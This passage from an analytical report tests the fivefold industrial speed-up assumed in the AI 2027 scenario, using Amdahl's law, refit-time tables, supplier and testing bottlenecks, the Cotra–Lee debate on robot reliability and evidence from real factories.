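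Kokotajlo's five-year baseline is much faster than the wartime record. By his summary, output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. On that path, production of 10,000 robots a year would grow to about one million a year after five years, compared with a billion in his baseline. Todd thought that five years of tenfold annual growth sounded like a lot.

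Going from five years to one is a fivefold speed-up, the same as in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo argues that bottlenecks leave room for it by pointing to SpaceX, which seems to him to move about five times as fast as the rival rocket company Blue Origin. The example suggests that slow organizations waste a lot of time. But the wartime plants that *AI 2027* uses as its baseline were already working with great urgency, so they probably had less time to save. Todd guessed that superintelligence would make the process 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, and he agreed that fivefold was plausible. Neither man derived the figure from a study of factories.

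### Testing the fivefold speed-up

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that determines when it finishes. Suppose that a share *s* of that time can't be shortened, and that AI makes the rest *k* times faster. Then:

total speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The total speedup can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes, so a fivefold gain requires *s* to be below 20%. If *s* is only just below 20%, AI has to speed up everything else enormously to reach that gain.

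| Share that can't be shortened | How much faster the rest must go |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 15% | 17 times |
| 19% | 81 times |
| 20% or more | No speed is enough |

The economists Jones and Tonetti apply a similar idea to whole economies. In their model of automation, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

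The next table applies the formula to a car plant that takes ten months to refit, the slower end of Denain and Rivière's range. The length of each stage and the minimum times are this report's assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works.

| Stage | Months now (assumed) | Cautious minimum (assumed) | Favorable minimum (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordering | 1 | 0 | 0 |
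| Tool delivery | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Installation | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Testing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share that can't be shortened | | 30% | 15% |
| Total time if the rest goes 10 times faster | | 3.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Speed-up | | 2.7 times | 4.3 times |

In the cautious case, AI could make building at most 3.3 times faster. In the favorable case, it could make building five times faster, but only if everything that can be shortened goes 17 times faster. At Fremont, removing Tesla's old car line took 46 days, which alone is 15% of ten months, though a larger crew could presumably have done it sooner.

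Preparation changes the result more than intelligence does. If a company had already ordered and received its tools, six months of work would remain, of which 1.5 months, on a cautious estimate, could not be shortened. AI that did the other 4.5 months of work ten times faster would bring the total to about two months, a fifth of the original ten. Human managers planned Tesla's fast schedule at Fremont, which depended on the same kind of early buying. A government that began ordering machine tools before AGI arrived could get much of the same benefit, though it would still have spent months waiting for the tools.

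Binder's assumptions are closer to the cautious case. He assumes AI removes all regulatory delay and cuts most production and plant start-up times to about a third. He also includes limits that AI can't reduce, such as the time concrete takes to harden.

The formula describes one plant. If a government refitted hundreds at once, the plants would compete for the same toolmakers, and most would wait longer for deliveries. But AI could lower *s* by designing a robot that needs fewer special tools.

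### Suppliers and physical tests

A reader of Todd's article objected that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on layers of suppliers across whole regions, and a shortage of a single chip can stop the line. The reader also thought that each robot would need lengthy calibration and that reaching mass production would take 20 years.

AI could respond to shortages by tracking every part, finding substitutes and ordering ahead. This would work well for ordinary components, but less well for parts that only a few specialized plants can make. When readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips would be the bottleneck, Binder answered that chip plants are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra plants to make up for long lead times. But he conceded that his tables might miss a chip shortage because they group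 chipmaking into a larger industry. They could miss a shortage of robot gearboxes for the same reason.

Chipmaking also shows that faster office work may do little to speed up production. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer who works on reducing defects expects AGI to do some engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster. But Binder estimates that processing an advanced wafer takes about 90 days, and assumes that AI could cut this to about 30.

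Physical tests have a similar limit. AI could replace many of them with simulations and run the rest in parallel, which would save months when engineers normally try one design after another. But a thousand-hour endurance test still takes six weeks, no matter how many copies of the part are tested at once. A company could skip the test and replace any parts that fail later, which might be acceptable for a robot that moves boxes but not for one that works beside people.

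Some economists doubt that bottlenecks would hold growth back for long. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough to new tasks. In one simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but the timeline in *AI 2027* is only months.

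### Reliability, know-how and robots as builders

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could maintain and expand its own industrial base if everyone died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

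Lee's main concern is reliability. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would cost too much to use, even if it could do every task. He also expects 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots. He cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Cotra replies that poor software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing designs useful.

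Their other disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody writes down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Someone would still have to make the first faulty parts to learn from them, but AI could share each lesson with every other factory the same day, whereas wartime plants had to teach millions of beginners separately.

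The *AI 2027* scenario requires much less than what Cotra and Lee are debating, because people still do most of the physical work when its zones open. Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. His doubts therefore apply more to Forethought's second stage than to its first.

Robots could eventually speed up construction as well. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night, with AI handling the logistics, might build a large plant in three to six months, compared with one or two years for most factories today. But that requires many reliable robots, so human crews would have to build the first factories.

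### Evidence from real factories

The growth models are based on economic statistics and assumptions, not on measurements of AI running factories or building sites. Actual projects provide little evidence. People managed the construction of Colossus, the datacenter that *AI 2027* cites as a precedent. People also managed Tesla's conversion at Fremont and Figure AI's rapid growth in 2026, and the reported times don't show how much of the speed, if any, came from AI rather than from money and preparation.

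The data on older kinds of industrial AI are better. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 to study tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, especially older firms, and gains came later as firms adjusted. Today's systems are far more capable and could guide some of that adjustment, but a fivefold speed-up within months leaves almost no time for an initial drop.

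The Army's shell plant at Mesquite may provide a more direct test once its new AI is in use. But General Dynamics is replacing most of the machinery at the same time, so even a success would be hard to credit to the AI.
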